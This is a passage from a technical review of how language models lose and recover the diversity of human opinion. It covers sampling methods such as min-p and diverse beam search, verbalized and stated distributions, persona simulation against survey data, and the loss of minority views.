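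Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. At temperature 1.5, Mistral 7B solved 18.4% of a set of grade-school math problems with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. On graduate-level science questions at temperature 3, the scores were 24.6% with min-p and 0.5% with top-p, but these questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. On the math problems, both methods did much better at temperature 0.7, where top-p scored 36.1% and min-p 35.2%.

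In the original min-p study, people also rated stories by Llama 3 70B for quality and diversity. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, found that the analysis had left out a third of the ratings, all of them for ordinary sampling without truncation. They compared min-p with the other two methods in the high-diversity setting, and min-p was significantly better in five of 12 comparisons, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests. They also ran the math problems on small models from four families. When every method had the same amount of tuning, min-p was mostly indistinguishable from the others.

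Nguyen and colleagues added the missing ratings and ran a second human study, which they say supports their conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p wins in that study only at settings where it scores lower than it does at other settings. Min-p probably limits the damage from very high temperatures, but there is little reason to use such temperatures if lower ones give better text. Neither group tested min-p on opinions, and truncation methods such as min-p can only remove answers by themselves.

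Min-p also left much of the repetition in open-ended writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to 100 prompts. They measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. With min-p at temperature 2, 81% of response pairs scored above 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) object that responses to the same prompt can score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. They accept that some repetition remains, because pairs in the *Artificial Hivemind* data exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as their own pairs with different ideas.

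### Choosing candidates that differ from one another

Temperature and truncation methods generate each answer separately, so a hundred samples can all give the same answer. Other methods generate several candidates together and penalize similarity among them. These methods developed from beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts and extends them one word at a time. Beam search usually produces near copies because most of its candidates share the same probable beginning.

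In *Diverse Beam Search* (2016), Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues split the candidates into groups:

1. Extend the first group as usual.
2. Extend the second group, but lower the score of any word that the first group has just chosen.
3. Do the same for each later group, with a penalty for every earlier group that chose the word.
4. Move on to the next word and repeat.

The method subtracts a penalty, λ, from a word's log-probability for each earlier group that chose it. Values between 0.2 and 0.8 worked well for most tasks, including image description and translation. A very confident model needs a larger λ. If the first words of three answers have probabilities of 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02, the log-probability of the first is higher than that of the second by ln(0.92/0.06), or 2.73. With λ at 0.5 and one candidate per group, six groups would choose the first word before the seventh chose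 the second. A much larger λ can produce ungrammatical text.

*Determinantal Beam Search* (2021) scores the whole set of candidates jointly instead of group by group. Its translation test measured overlap in wording, which does not detect paraphrases. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares meanings through embeddings. The first group of candidates follows the most probable path. Each other group starts in a different direction in the embedding space, and the method gradually shifts to pushing the groups away from their nearest neighbors. It rejects any candidate whose probability-based quality score falls too far below the first group's. With 25 attempts per problem, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose by 1.4% to 5.2%, depending on the benchmark. *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026) describes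 a related method, Avoidance Decoding, which penalizes tokens that would make a new answer resemble earlier ones.

These gains come from tasks where one correct answer among many attempts is enough. For opinions, a set of different candidates is useful for writing a response that lists the available views, but it doesn't show how common those views are. Distances between embeddings may also reflect topic more than opinion. Two essays for and against more school funding share most of their vocabulary, while two essays in favor can be far apart if one discusses rural buses and the other university research.

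### Pluralistic decoding and model steering

Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025), in *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, specify the perspectives directly. Their pluralistic decoding uses a written comment from each perspective a and combines the resulting predictions:

p(x|A) = softmax( Σ H(p(x|c_a)) · [(1 + α) log p(x|c_a) − α log p(x)] )

Here p(x) is the model's prediction without a comment, p(x|c_a) is its prediction with perspective a's comment, and H is entropy. The bracket amplifies the change made by the comment. Suppose the model gives answer B a probability of 20% without a comment and 40% with one. With α at 0.2, as in their experiments, the bracket alone raises B from 40% to 45%. The formula then weights each perspective by its entropy, adds the results and turns the total into probabilities.

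The formula can work against the minority preferences it is meant to strengthen. A perspective that leads the model to put nearly all the probability on one answer has low entropy, so it gets little weight. In this example, a comment that leads the model to give B a 99% probability moves the result towards B less than one that leads it to give B 60%. The formula also adds perspectives instead of averaging them, which can amplify agreement. If six comments each produce a 60/40 split in favor of A, the result is 70/30.

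The second method, model steering, changes the model's internal activity. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates this activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Luo and colleagues run 50 examples through the model with and without comments from a given perspective, and average the difference in features. They then add this average when the model reads a new question, so the question doesn't need a comment.

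The tests ran the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on GlobalOpinionQA and two legal tasks, detecting hate speech and detecting harmful misinformation. The table gives Jensen-Shannon distances for the opinion questions, where lower is better, and F1 scores for the legal tasks, where higher is better. F1 combines the share of violations a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Each cell lists Llama first and Gemma second.

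| Method | Opinion distance | Hate speech F1 | Misinformation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.345 / 0.414 | 15.3 / 36.8 | 16.1 / 12.6 |
| Three examples in the prompt | 0.347 / 0.290 | 33.0 / 46.3 | 7.4 / 5.1 |
| Comments and pluralistic decoding | 0.245 / 0.239 | 23.7 / 77.7 | 18.7 / 18.9 |
| Steering from 50 examples | 0.291 / 0.289 | 30.4 / 21.4 | 16.9 / 17.8 |
| Steering and pluralistic decoding | 0.291 / 0.318 | 28.9 / 15.2 | 16.7 / 17.3 |

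Pluralistic decoding with comments came closest to national opinion, but the plain prompt had no comments, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the decoding formula from that of the comments. Luo and colleagues found in preliminary tests that pluralistic decoding did not significantly change the output. The comments, which for opinion questions came from the community models of Modular Pluralism, may therefore explain most of the gain.

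Steering is more promising where nobody can supply a comment for every question. It improved the opinion match for both models. For Gemma, however, it only equaled putting three examples in the prompt, and it worsened hate speech detection. Combining steering with pluralistic decoding did not help. Luo and colleagues report that steering produces more nonsensical text, and they suspect that it pushes the network's activity too far from what it learned in training. Steering also requires a suitable autoencoder, which can take more resources to train than adapting the model itself.

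### An early word can fix the opinion

Suppose a model begins its answer to a question about education spending with "Yes" 92% of the time, and each of the next 99 words has ten equally good alternatives. The model can then write 10^99 different answers that begin with "Yes", but they may all support higher spending. Most of the randomness affects the wording because the first word has already settled the position.

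*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found a similar difference between wording and meaning. Lowering a base model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 and raising its top-p from 0.7 to 0.95 reduced lexical diversity by 18%, but reduced a measure based on whether answers imply or contradict one another by only 3%.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for the individual tokens that determine a model's final answer. They took an answer from GPT-3.5, replaced one token at a time with a probable alternative, and sampled many continuations from each point. On one factual question, the correct actress remained the most likely answer until the 34th token, after which nearly every continuation named a different one. Even punctuation marks could change the answer. An essay that opens with "Schools are underfunded" is similarly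 unlikely to end by opposing more money, though their tasks did not measure political opinions.

This suggests adding randomness only where the model chooses its position. Intent-Factored Generation, a method that *Gacha Decoding* (2026) uses for comparison, comes close to this. It samples a short plan at a temperature of 1.2, then writes the response in a separate step. For opinion questions, the plan could state the position to defend. This would keep a high temperature from garbling the response, but the positions would still come from the model's own probabilities. If those were 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02, a temperature of 1.2 would change them only to about 0.87, 0.09 and 0.04.

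## Asking the model to state the distribution, and whether training loses the spread or hides it

Decoding methods can only work with the probabilities a model already gives its answers. A developer can also ask the model what share of American adults hold each view on education spending, instead of asking what the government should do about it. This change of question may be enough if post-training only changed how the model responds, but if post-training erased what the base model had learned about disagreement, only more training can restore it.

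Both positions have support. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, which tested book reviews and code, reports that changing the sampling or the prompt did too little to restore diversity, and suggests that alignment training is the cause. Lake, Choi and Durrett, in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024), found little evidence that this training suppresses useful information. They think most of the apparent drop in diversity is harmless and occurs because trained models leave out irrelevant material and write longer responses that cover what several base-model responses would have covered. Even if they are right, a response that covers several views (Overton pluralism) does not reproduce how common each view is among people (distributional pluralism).

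### Raters prefer typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that much of the spread is recoverable. Their explanation of the collapse starts with the raters. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so a rater may choose the more conventional of two equally good answers. Leaving out a noise term, they write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

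Here r_true is the real quality of the answer, the base model's probability π_ref stands in for how typical the text is, and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Putting this reward into the usual formula for the optimum of RLHF gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, and training raises their base-model probabilities to the power γ. If α equals β, γ is 2, which has the same effect as sampling at temperature 0.5. If the base model matched the public on education spending, training would then raise the probability of "a top priority" from 54% to 70% and lower that of "should not be done" from 4% to 0.4%, even though no rater thinks the majority view is the better answer.

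To test for this bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had scored as equally correct. The response that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness score, with an estimated α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. In four preference datasets, checked with five other base models, the preferred response was the more probable one 54 to 62% of the time. GPT-4 rather than people made the judgments in one of these datasets.

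The estimates show the direction of the bias better than its size. With β at 0.1, an α of 0.57 would make γ 6.7, enough to turn the public's 54% into 96%. However, the regression used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For two replies of 100 tokens each, the estimate becomes an α of 0.0057 in the formula, which makes γ only about 1.06.

### Verbalized Sampling

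The remedy is to prompt the model to sample five responses to the user's request at random from the full distribution and give each a numeric probability. Asking only for responses with a probability below 0.10 produces more unusual ones.

Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. If the prompt asks for a joke about coffee, the response is the same joke each time. If it asks for five jokes, the response is a list that doesn't show which jokes are more common. If it asks for five jokes with probabilities, the response is a distribution, which can resemble the one the base model learned. The resemblance isn't guaranteed, but it appeared in one check, where the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet generated for the 50 US states were close to the frequencies of the states' names in a large collection of pretraining text (a KL divergence of 0.12).

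In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct prompt did, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. But much of the benefit may come from asking for several responses at once. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), human raters gave pairs of jokes 1.83 with a direct prompt, 2.93 with a request for a plain list and 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling. The gap between the list and Verbalized Sampling was larger for poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a simple request for all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the simple request reached 92.8% coverage and Verbalized Sampling 77.6%. With an 8B Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

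A plain list can therefore be enough for variety, but matching a population also requires the probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues had Tülu 3 70B continue poems at each stage of its training and measured how much the results differed in meaning. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With a direct prompt, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, but with Verbalized Sampling it stayed around 30%. About two thirds of the base model's variety was therefore still available after post-training, though the method didn't recover the rest. Varied poems are only indirect evidence about opinions.

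In another experiment, models played people whom a persuader asks to donate to the charity Save the Children. Verbalized Sampling brought the distribution of donations closer to the distribution among real people than direct prompting did. With this method, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on real conversations of this kind.

### Three ways to get a distribution from one model

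Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested stated distributions on survey questions. They compared three ways of getting a distribution from the same model:

- the probabilities it gives the answer letters
- a sequence of 30 answers that it writes in one response, such as "ABBBAABD…"
- a stated distribution, such as "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%"

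The questions came from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA (100 each) and from a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The prompts named a group, and some also gave the group's real answers to five similar questions. The table shows the average total variation distance from the group's answers.

| Model | Letter probabilities | 30 written answers | Stated distribution |
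|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude Opus (2024 version) | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Claude Haiku (2024 version) | – | 0.309 | 0.254 |

The letter probabilities were less accurate than giving every option an equal share, which scores 0.363. The stated distribution was the most accurate for every model. Meister and colleagues call the difference between the last two columns the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Some of this gap is unavoidable sampling noise, because 30 random draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

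Adjusting the temperature of GPT-4's letter probabilities reduced their distance to the distribution of people's answers from 0.550 to 0.273. This suggests that the probabilities still contained much of the information about people's answers, and that the model was mainly overconfident. The same adjustment reduced Llama 3 70B's distance only from 0.495 to 0.469, although its stated distributions were almost as good as GPT-4's. Researchers who evaluate only letter probabilities could therefore conclude that a model has lost information that they could still get with another prompt.

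Meister and colleagues also asked crowd workers to estimate how each group had answered. On the American questions and the book survey, the workers' estimates were 0.250 away from the real answers, while GPT-4's stated distributions were closer, at 0.204. The researchers don't find this very encouraging, because people are known to be poor at guessing the views of the opposing party.

### GPT-4o can state a 70/30 split but not sample it

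Jang, Kim and Lee examine the same gap in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (July 2026). They told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and repeated the request 200 times at temperature 1. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. Yet it could state the split correctly in a single response.

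Another prompt told GPT-4o to answer 1 half of the time, 5 half of the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. It always answered 1, so it avoided the excluded answers but ignored the even split between 1 and 5. Raising the temperature is not a practical solution. In the 70/30 test, the top answer's logit exceeded the other's by more than 14. Even with a gap of 14, recovering the split would take a temperature of about 17, and the highest setting available is 2.

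Jang and colleagues then had the model choose a random number between 0 and 1 and give the answer whose range contained it. This barely helped, because the model's choice of number wasn't random either. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52%. Models from five other families, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also favored certain numbers. The average distance from the requested distribution across five tasks was 0.52 with a plain request and 0.48 with the random-number procedure. It fell to 0.03 when the model stated the probabilities and an ordinary computer program drew the answers.

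To find out where the problem comes from, the researchers measured the sampling error of OLMo-2-7B at each published stage of its training:

| Stage | Average distance from the requested distribution |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 0.442 |

Further pretraining on ordinary text and code did not increase the error. Qwen2.5-7B's error was 0.203 as a base model, 0.168 after a large amount of this additional pretraining, and 0.540 after instruction tuning. Jang and colleagues also added varying fractions of the parameter changes from instruction tuning to a base model, keeping the prompt constant, and larger fractions generally gave larger errors. Since the error already grows during supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization can't be the only cause.

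These results show that post-training damages sampling, but not whether it damages what a model has learned about public opinion. The prompts contained the correct percentages, and a model can repeat "70% A, 30% B" without having learned anything about people.

The researchers' test on real opinions is more relevant. They took 100 five-option questions from OpinionQA and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 personas with varied demographic traits. The pooled answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the Pew results. The distance was 0.22 when a single prompt asked for the population's distribution, with no personas, and 0.23 with Verbalized Sampling. Lack of variation in the answers is a better explanation for the personas' larger distance than an unrepresentative set of personas. In repeated tests on 20 of the questions, 57% of persona-question pairs produced the same answer in all 50 calls,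 and matching the personas to the people who had answered each question did not reduce the distance (0.48).

Even on the 25 questions where stated distributions were least accurate, their average distance was lower than that of personas (0.34 versus 0.49).

### Varying the prompt when each persona needs an answer

A stated distribution doesn't give each simulated person an answer, which some simulations need. For these, Jang and colleagues propose Prompt-Perturbed Argyle, named after the lead researcher on silicon sampling. It keeps each persona's description and randomly varies three other features of the prompt from call to call:

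- the order of the answer options (four versions)
- the wording of the question (three versions)
- the position of the persona's description in the prompt (three versions)

This gives 36 possible prompts per question, and the number of calls stays the same. The method reduced GPT-4o's distance from the Pew results from 0.46 to 0.36, an improvement of 21%. The researchers found a similar pattern in three small open models:

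| Model | Stated distribution | Personas, fixed prompt | Personas, varied prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.293 | 0.436 | 0.276 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.241 | 0.525 | 0.345 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 | 0.465 | 0.304 |

When a model's answers have collapsed, almost any added variation, even noise, reduces their measured distance from the human distribution. For example, if a model tends to pick the first option, shuffling the options spreads its answers without making them more representative. Jang and colleagues offer some evidence that varying the prompts does more than add noise. With varied prompts, the differences between Democratic and Republican personas followed the real differences more closely (the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.68). For the two Qwen models, the pooled answers were also closer to the model's own stated distribution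 than to equal shares. Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening phrases had no such benefit. The researchers don't know why reordering the options changes an answer that is otherwise almost fixed.

### State the distribution, draw a position, then write

These findings suggest a way to produce varied answers in ordinary text. The model first estimates how common each view is, and later writes an answer, while a separate program makes the random choice in between:

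1. Ask the model to list the positions that a named population holds on the question and to give each one's share.
2. Have a program rescale the shares to sum to 1, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and select the position whose range contains it.
3. In a new prompt, ask the model to answer the user from that position.

For the education question, the ranges are 0 to 0.54 for "a top priority", 0.54 to 0.88 for "important, but not a top priority", 0.88 to 0.96 for the lower-priority option, and 0.96 to 1 for "should not be done". If the program draws 0.91, the model writes an answer that gives education spending a lower priority. Over many conversations, the four positions appear at their stated rates. This works even if the model always responds to the same instruction in the same way, because the third step needs only one reliable answer per position.

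Meister and colleagues recommend using an outside sampler for models with a large knowledge-to-simulation gap, and Jang and colleagues got their most accurate results with requested distributions by using one. Neither group tested the final step, which is writing a full answer from the selected position. Zhang and colleagues came closest in their donation experiment. In one version, the model proposed five replies with probabilities at each turn, and the researchers drew one according to those probabilities. A related method, *SimpleStrat*, draws from different categories of answer (stratified sampling) for models that otherwise play "rock" in 99 out of 100 games of rock paper scissors.

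A developer would need to check that the written answers keep to the selected position. If post-training has made a model reluctant to argue against education spending, it may add so many qualifications that the answer supports more spending. The program would then record the correct share for each position, even though the shares in the answers users read were different.

### Stated distributions can be stable and wrong

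The outside sampler reproduces any error in the stated shares. GPT-4o's average distance of 0.22 was for well-known American surveys, and the model may have seen some of the published results in training, in which case the test partly measures memory. Pham, Qu and colleagues report in *Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models under Domain Shift* that the distributions models generate directly are often miscalibrated, and that existing prediction methods get worse when the culture or subject changes. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify a stated distribution in advance for a population without survey data.

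Asking a model repeatedly doesn't reveal such errors. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) had nine open-weight models state distributions for consumer choices, such as which of 300 American airports a traveler would fly to. Each model's most probable choices settled quickly over repeated requests, but different models settled on different ones. Even among Llama models of 8 to 405 billion parameters, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between distributions was 0.36 to 0.50, while changing the traveler's description or other details of the prompt shifted them by only 0.13 to 0.33. The study measured consistency, not accuracy, and its results may not carry over to political views. But when several models consistently give incompatible distributions for the same population, most of them must be wrong.

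The less common choices also varied more between responses. For one departure airport, Llama-3.3-70B named 19 destinations in its first response and 32 in total over 20 responses. The 8B model went from 29 to 100. If opinions vary in the same way, a rare view could appear in one stated distribution and be missing from the next, so a developer should average several distributions before sampling. Averaging can't add a view that the model never learned from its training text or leaves out every time.

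Survey data can reduce the remaining errors. Meister and colleagues found that giving models a group's real answers to five similar questions made most models' results more accurate. In the book survey, models playing Democrats chose "very unlikely to read" 13% of the time, compared with 33% for actual Democrats, and the examples greatly reduced this stereotype. A regression fitted to a few human distributions, as Kambhatla and colleagues propose, could also correct the stated shares before the program draws from them.

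### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The evidence so far suggests that post-training hides much of the spread rather than removing it, at least for common answers to American survey questions. Instruction-tuned models that give almost no variety when sampled can still state distributions much closer to the public's. But no experiment described here compares stated distributions on human opinions before and after post-training. Spectrum Tuning shows that the probabilities base models assign to answer letters match national opinion better than those of instruction-tuned models, but this would be true whether post-training removed the information or hid it.

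A decisive test would follow one model through its training:

1. Choose a model whose developer has published every stage, such as OLMo-2.
2. Use questions from surveys that took place after its training data ends.
3. At each stage, collect sampled answers and stated distributions, with the same examples in every prompt because base models don't reliably follow instructions.
4. Train a copy of each stage on the same small set of survey results, then test it on different questions.

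The fourth step is necessary because post-training could make a model worse at stating a distribution without removing the underlying information. If sampling gets worse from stage to stage but either the stated distributions or the retrained copies stay accurate, post-training hides the spread. If the stated distributions and the retrained copies both get worse too, the model has lost information. If the base model is already inaccurate on both, it probably never learned the population's views, and the developer needs new data.

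The researchers would also have to report the errors for uncommon answers separately, because the average distance barely changes when a model leaves out a view held by 4% of people.

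## Whether minority views survive

A method can bring a model's average answers closer to public opinion and still leave out a view held by one person in ten. The usual scores combine errors over all answers, people and questions, so leaving out a rare view has little effect on them.

### A small distance can hide a missing view

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate this with a group that splits 70, 20 and 10% among three answers. A model that predicts 70, 30 and 0% never gives the third answer, but its total variation distance from the group is only 0.1. The table compares this model with two other hypothetical models.

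| Model's shares | Total variation distance | Third answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 / 0 | 0.10 | missing |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.10 | correct share |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 0.20 | twice its share |

A developer who looked only at distance would see no difference between the first two models and would prefer the first to the third. On the education question, a model that never answers "should not be done" can have a distance of just 0.04. Even the models that Skobelev and colleagues trained on survey answers had median errors of 0.06 to 0.11, large enough for a view held by 4% of people to disappear.

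Combining groups can hide even larger errors. A model that swaps the answers of two equally sized groups still matches their combined answers. Reporting results for each group would expose the swap, but not the loss of a view that is rare in every group.

Results for small groups also have large sampling errors. Suppose 10% of a group holds a view and a survey reaches 50 of its members. The standard error of the measured share is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 50), or about four percentage points. Most such surveys would put the share between 2 and 18%, which is too imprecise to show whether a model that gives the view 5% of the time underrepresents it. If only 4% of the group holds the view, there is a 13% chance that none of the 50 respondents does, in which case training a model to match the survey would teach it never to express the view.

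In *DiverValue-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models match different people's preferences, every model scored 0% for East Asian participants over 65. The paper attributes this to too little data and doesn't treat it as a finding about older people. Wu and Bodhwani suggest partial pooling, a statistical method that makes estimates for small groups more stable by drawing on data from other groups. But pooling also makes a small group look more like the others, which is a drawback when testing whether its views differ.

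### Groups that become too similar or too different

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured whether simulated countries differ from one another as much as real ones do. Their measure has three steps:

1. For each survey question, average the countries' answer distributions, giving every country equal weight.
2. Calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each country and this average, then take the mean over all countries and questions.
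3. Divide the result for the simulated answers by the result for the human answers.

A result of 100% means the differences between countries are as large as in the human data. Lower values indicate flattening, and higher values indicate caricature.

To test whether ordinary scores would detect flattening, the researchers replaced each country's distribution of human answers with the average. The resulting error was only 9.3% of the median error in their model simulations on questions from the World Values Survey, and 2.3% on a personality questionnaire. Models already make such large errors that losing all national differences would barely change the score.

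In the simulations, each model answered six World Values Survey questions as 300 people from each of six countries, including Kenya, India and Germany. The researchers tested three kinds of persona. The first stated only the country, the second was a profile expanded from a one-line description, and the third listed many traits drawn from a fixed set. The table shows the results for two of the four open models.

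| Model and persona | Error (Jensen-Shannon divergence) | Differences between countries, compared with human data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, country only | 0.402 | 289% |
| Gemma-3-4B, expanded description | 0.331 | 99% |
| Gemma-3-4B, detailed traits | 0.339 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, country only | 0.247 | 439% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, expanded description | 0.123 | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, detailed traits | 0.085 | 27% |

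With Qwen3.5-27B, the personas with the lowest error preserved only about a quarter of the differences between countries. Personas with detailed traits flattened the differences most, for all four models on both questionnaires. Chae and colleagues note that their design may be partly responsible, because they drew the traits without regard to country. Personas that stated only the country always exaggerated the differences.

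This measure isn't sufficient either. Gemma scored 99% because the differences between countries were the right size, but its answers were far from those of real people. The measure can also stay the same if two countries swap positions.

*Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that models that matched a culture better gave less varied answers and moved towards the majority's preferences, to the detriment of marginalized groups.

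### Training on each group's most common answer

Groups within one country raise the same problem. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models predict each group's most common answer to 214 questions from the World Values Survey, which had 2,012 respondents in Singapore. They defined 98 groups by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, alone or in pairs, and counted a group's answer to a question only if at least 30 members had responded.

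GPT-4.1 was right 57.4% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned seven open models of up to 8 billion parameters on 50 of the groups and tested them on the other 48, which combined traits in new ways. Average accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. The best model, Sailor2-8B, improved from 35.6% to 72.0%. In free-text answers, the gains over the original models were small and often not statistically significant.

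Before training, the models predicted the answers of young, male, Chinese and Christian groups more accurately. Training reduced the differences in accuracy between groups, but Tan and colleagues report that it increased the differences in another measure, the average distance between the predicted and correct answers as a share of the scale.

That increase is relative to the highest error. Among the combinations of age and ethnicity, Malays aged 55 to 64 were the worst-served group, and their error fell from 0.313 to 0.215. The lowest error for any group fell from 0.232 to 0.145. The gap between the highest and lowest errors therefore narrowed slightly, from 0.081 to 0.070, but grew from 26% to 33% of the highest error. Error fell for every listed group, though proportionally less for the worst-served one.

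Using each group's most common answer as the training target is a more serious problem for minority views. Suppose 45% of a group chooses one answer and 40% another. The training data contain only the first answer, so a model that learns the data perfectly gives that answer every time it plays a member of the group. On 49 of the 214 questions, all groups had the same most common answer, so the targets for those questions contained no disagreement. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may silence minorities within groups and recommend training on full distributions in future.

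Using full distributions, as Suh and colleagues did for American groups, avoids this loss. But some methods that use them can still make results worse for some groups, as happened with the regression that Kambhatla and colleagues fitted to survey shares.

### Views that disappear before training starts

Preference optimization can lose a view before training starts, because raters can choose only from the answers they see. Those answers usually come from language models, which tend to produce similar ones.

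*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, the raters' choices may show whether they prefer short or long replies, but not that some wanted a religious one.

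To measure how common this problem is, the researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday chatbot requests, each with four responses to choose from. Most of the requests tested one of two contrasts from research on the World Values Survey. The first is between traditional and secular values. The second is between survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, and self-expression values, which emphasize personal autonomy.

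People's preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers also had 21 models respond to the same requests, and a judge based on GPT-4o classified the responses. In English, all 21 models leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and only 41% of people's preference scores fell within the range the models covered. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

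Preference datasets typically offer raters up to four candidate responses. When a model generated four by ordinary sampling, the set included a traditional response 15% of the time and one that reflected survival values 30% of the time. A rater who wanted a traditional response would therefore usually have none to choose. Raising the sampling temperature didn't reliably help, because more varied wording doesn't necessarily express more varied values.

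As a remedy, the researchers propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. They implemented this by asking one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival response to 53%.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how well four standard alignment methods, from prompting to reinforcement learning, could steer a model towards each kind of value. All four worked poorly with candidate responses from PRISM, an existing dataset whose responses came from 21 models. They worked much better when a single model had written the candidates with the new prompt. The researchers used this kind of sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from people in the same five countries.

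This is the best evidence that part of the loss comes from the data and is easy to repair. However, 40% of the sets still had no traditional response. The traditional responses in the other sets were generated by a model to suit traditional readers, so they could be stereotypes. Better candidates also leave the training objective unchanged. If 60% of raters prefer the secular reply, standard preference optimization can still train the model to give that reply nearly every time.

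### A rare answer and a rare way of thinking

So far, a minority view has meant an answer that few people choose. It can also mean a strand of thought with its own reasons and vocabulary. The 4% of Americans who oppose higher education spending may include libertarians who want the state out of schooling, religious parents who homeschool, and people who think schools waste the money they have. A model could match that share exactly by opposing higher spending 4% of the time, but if it always complained about waste, it would leave out the other two strands.

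A model can also lose some of the reasons people have for holding a majority view. A socialist and an employer who needs skilled workers may both call education spending a top priority. If a model always gives the employer's reasons, survey questions about priorities won't reveal that the socialist's are missing. Wu and Bodhwani note more generally that matching how often people give an answer doesn't show that a model has recovered their reasons for it.

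Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared people's moral judgments with those of language models in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, with an average of 32 replies to each. They had a model reword the dilemmas to reduce the chance that other models would recognize them. Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had, each time calling the behavior acceptable or unacceptable and giving a reason.

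When people largely agreed, the models' verdicts were similar to theirs. When people were almost evenly divided, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models (such as GPT-4o mini and o1) differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. The models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

The researchers compared the reasons by sorting the values mentioned in them into 60 categories. Each group's ten most common values accounted for 81.6% of mentions by models but only 35.2% of mentions by people. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's. Nine of the top ten values were the same for both groups, so the models used common human values and rarely mentioned the others.

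The proposed remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, draws a few values at random for each response, based on how often people mention them in dilemmas on the same topic, and prompts the model to judge the dilemma by those values. This reduced the average difference in verdicts to 8 points, compared with 22 for a panel of different models. The top ten values' share of mentions fell to 51.3%.

The improvement on the most divided dilemmas, from 31 points to 5, looks too good, because even a model that gave each verdict at exactly the human rate would be off by about seven points on average over 32 answers, by chance alone. The value frequencies also came from all the human replies in the dataset, including those used to score the method, so a test on new dilemmas would be more convincing. Still, the drop from 81.6% to 51.3% suggests that models can argue from less common values when a prompt supplies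 them.

However, sixty categories are too broad to identify most strands of thought. For example, a libertarian and a feminist may both appeal to autonomy but mean different things by it.

### Unusual writing is the first to be lost

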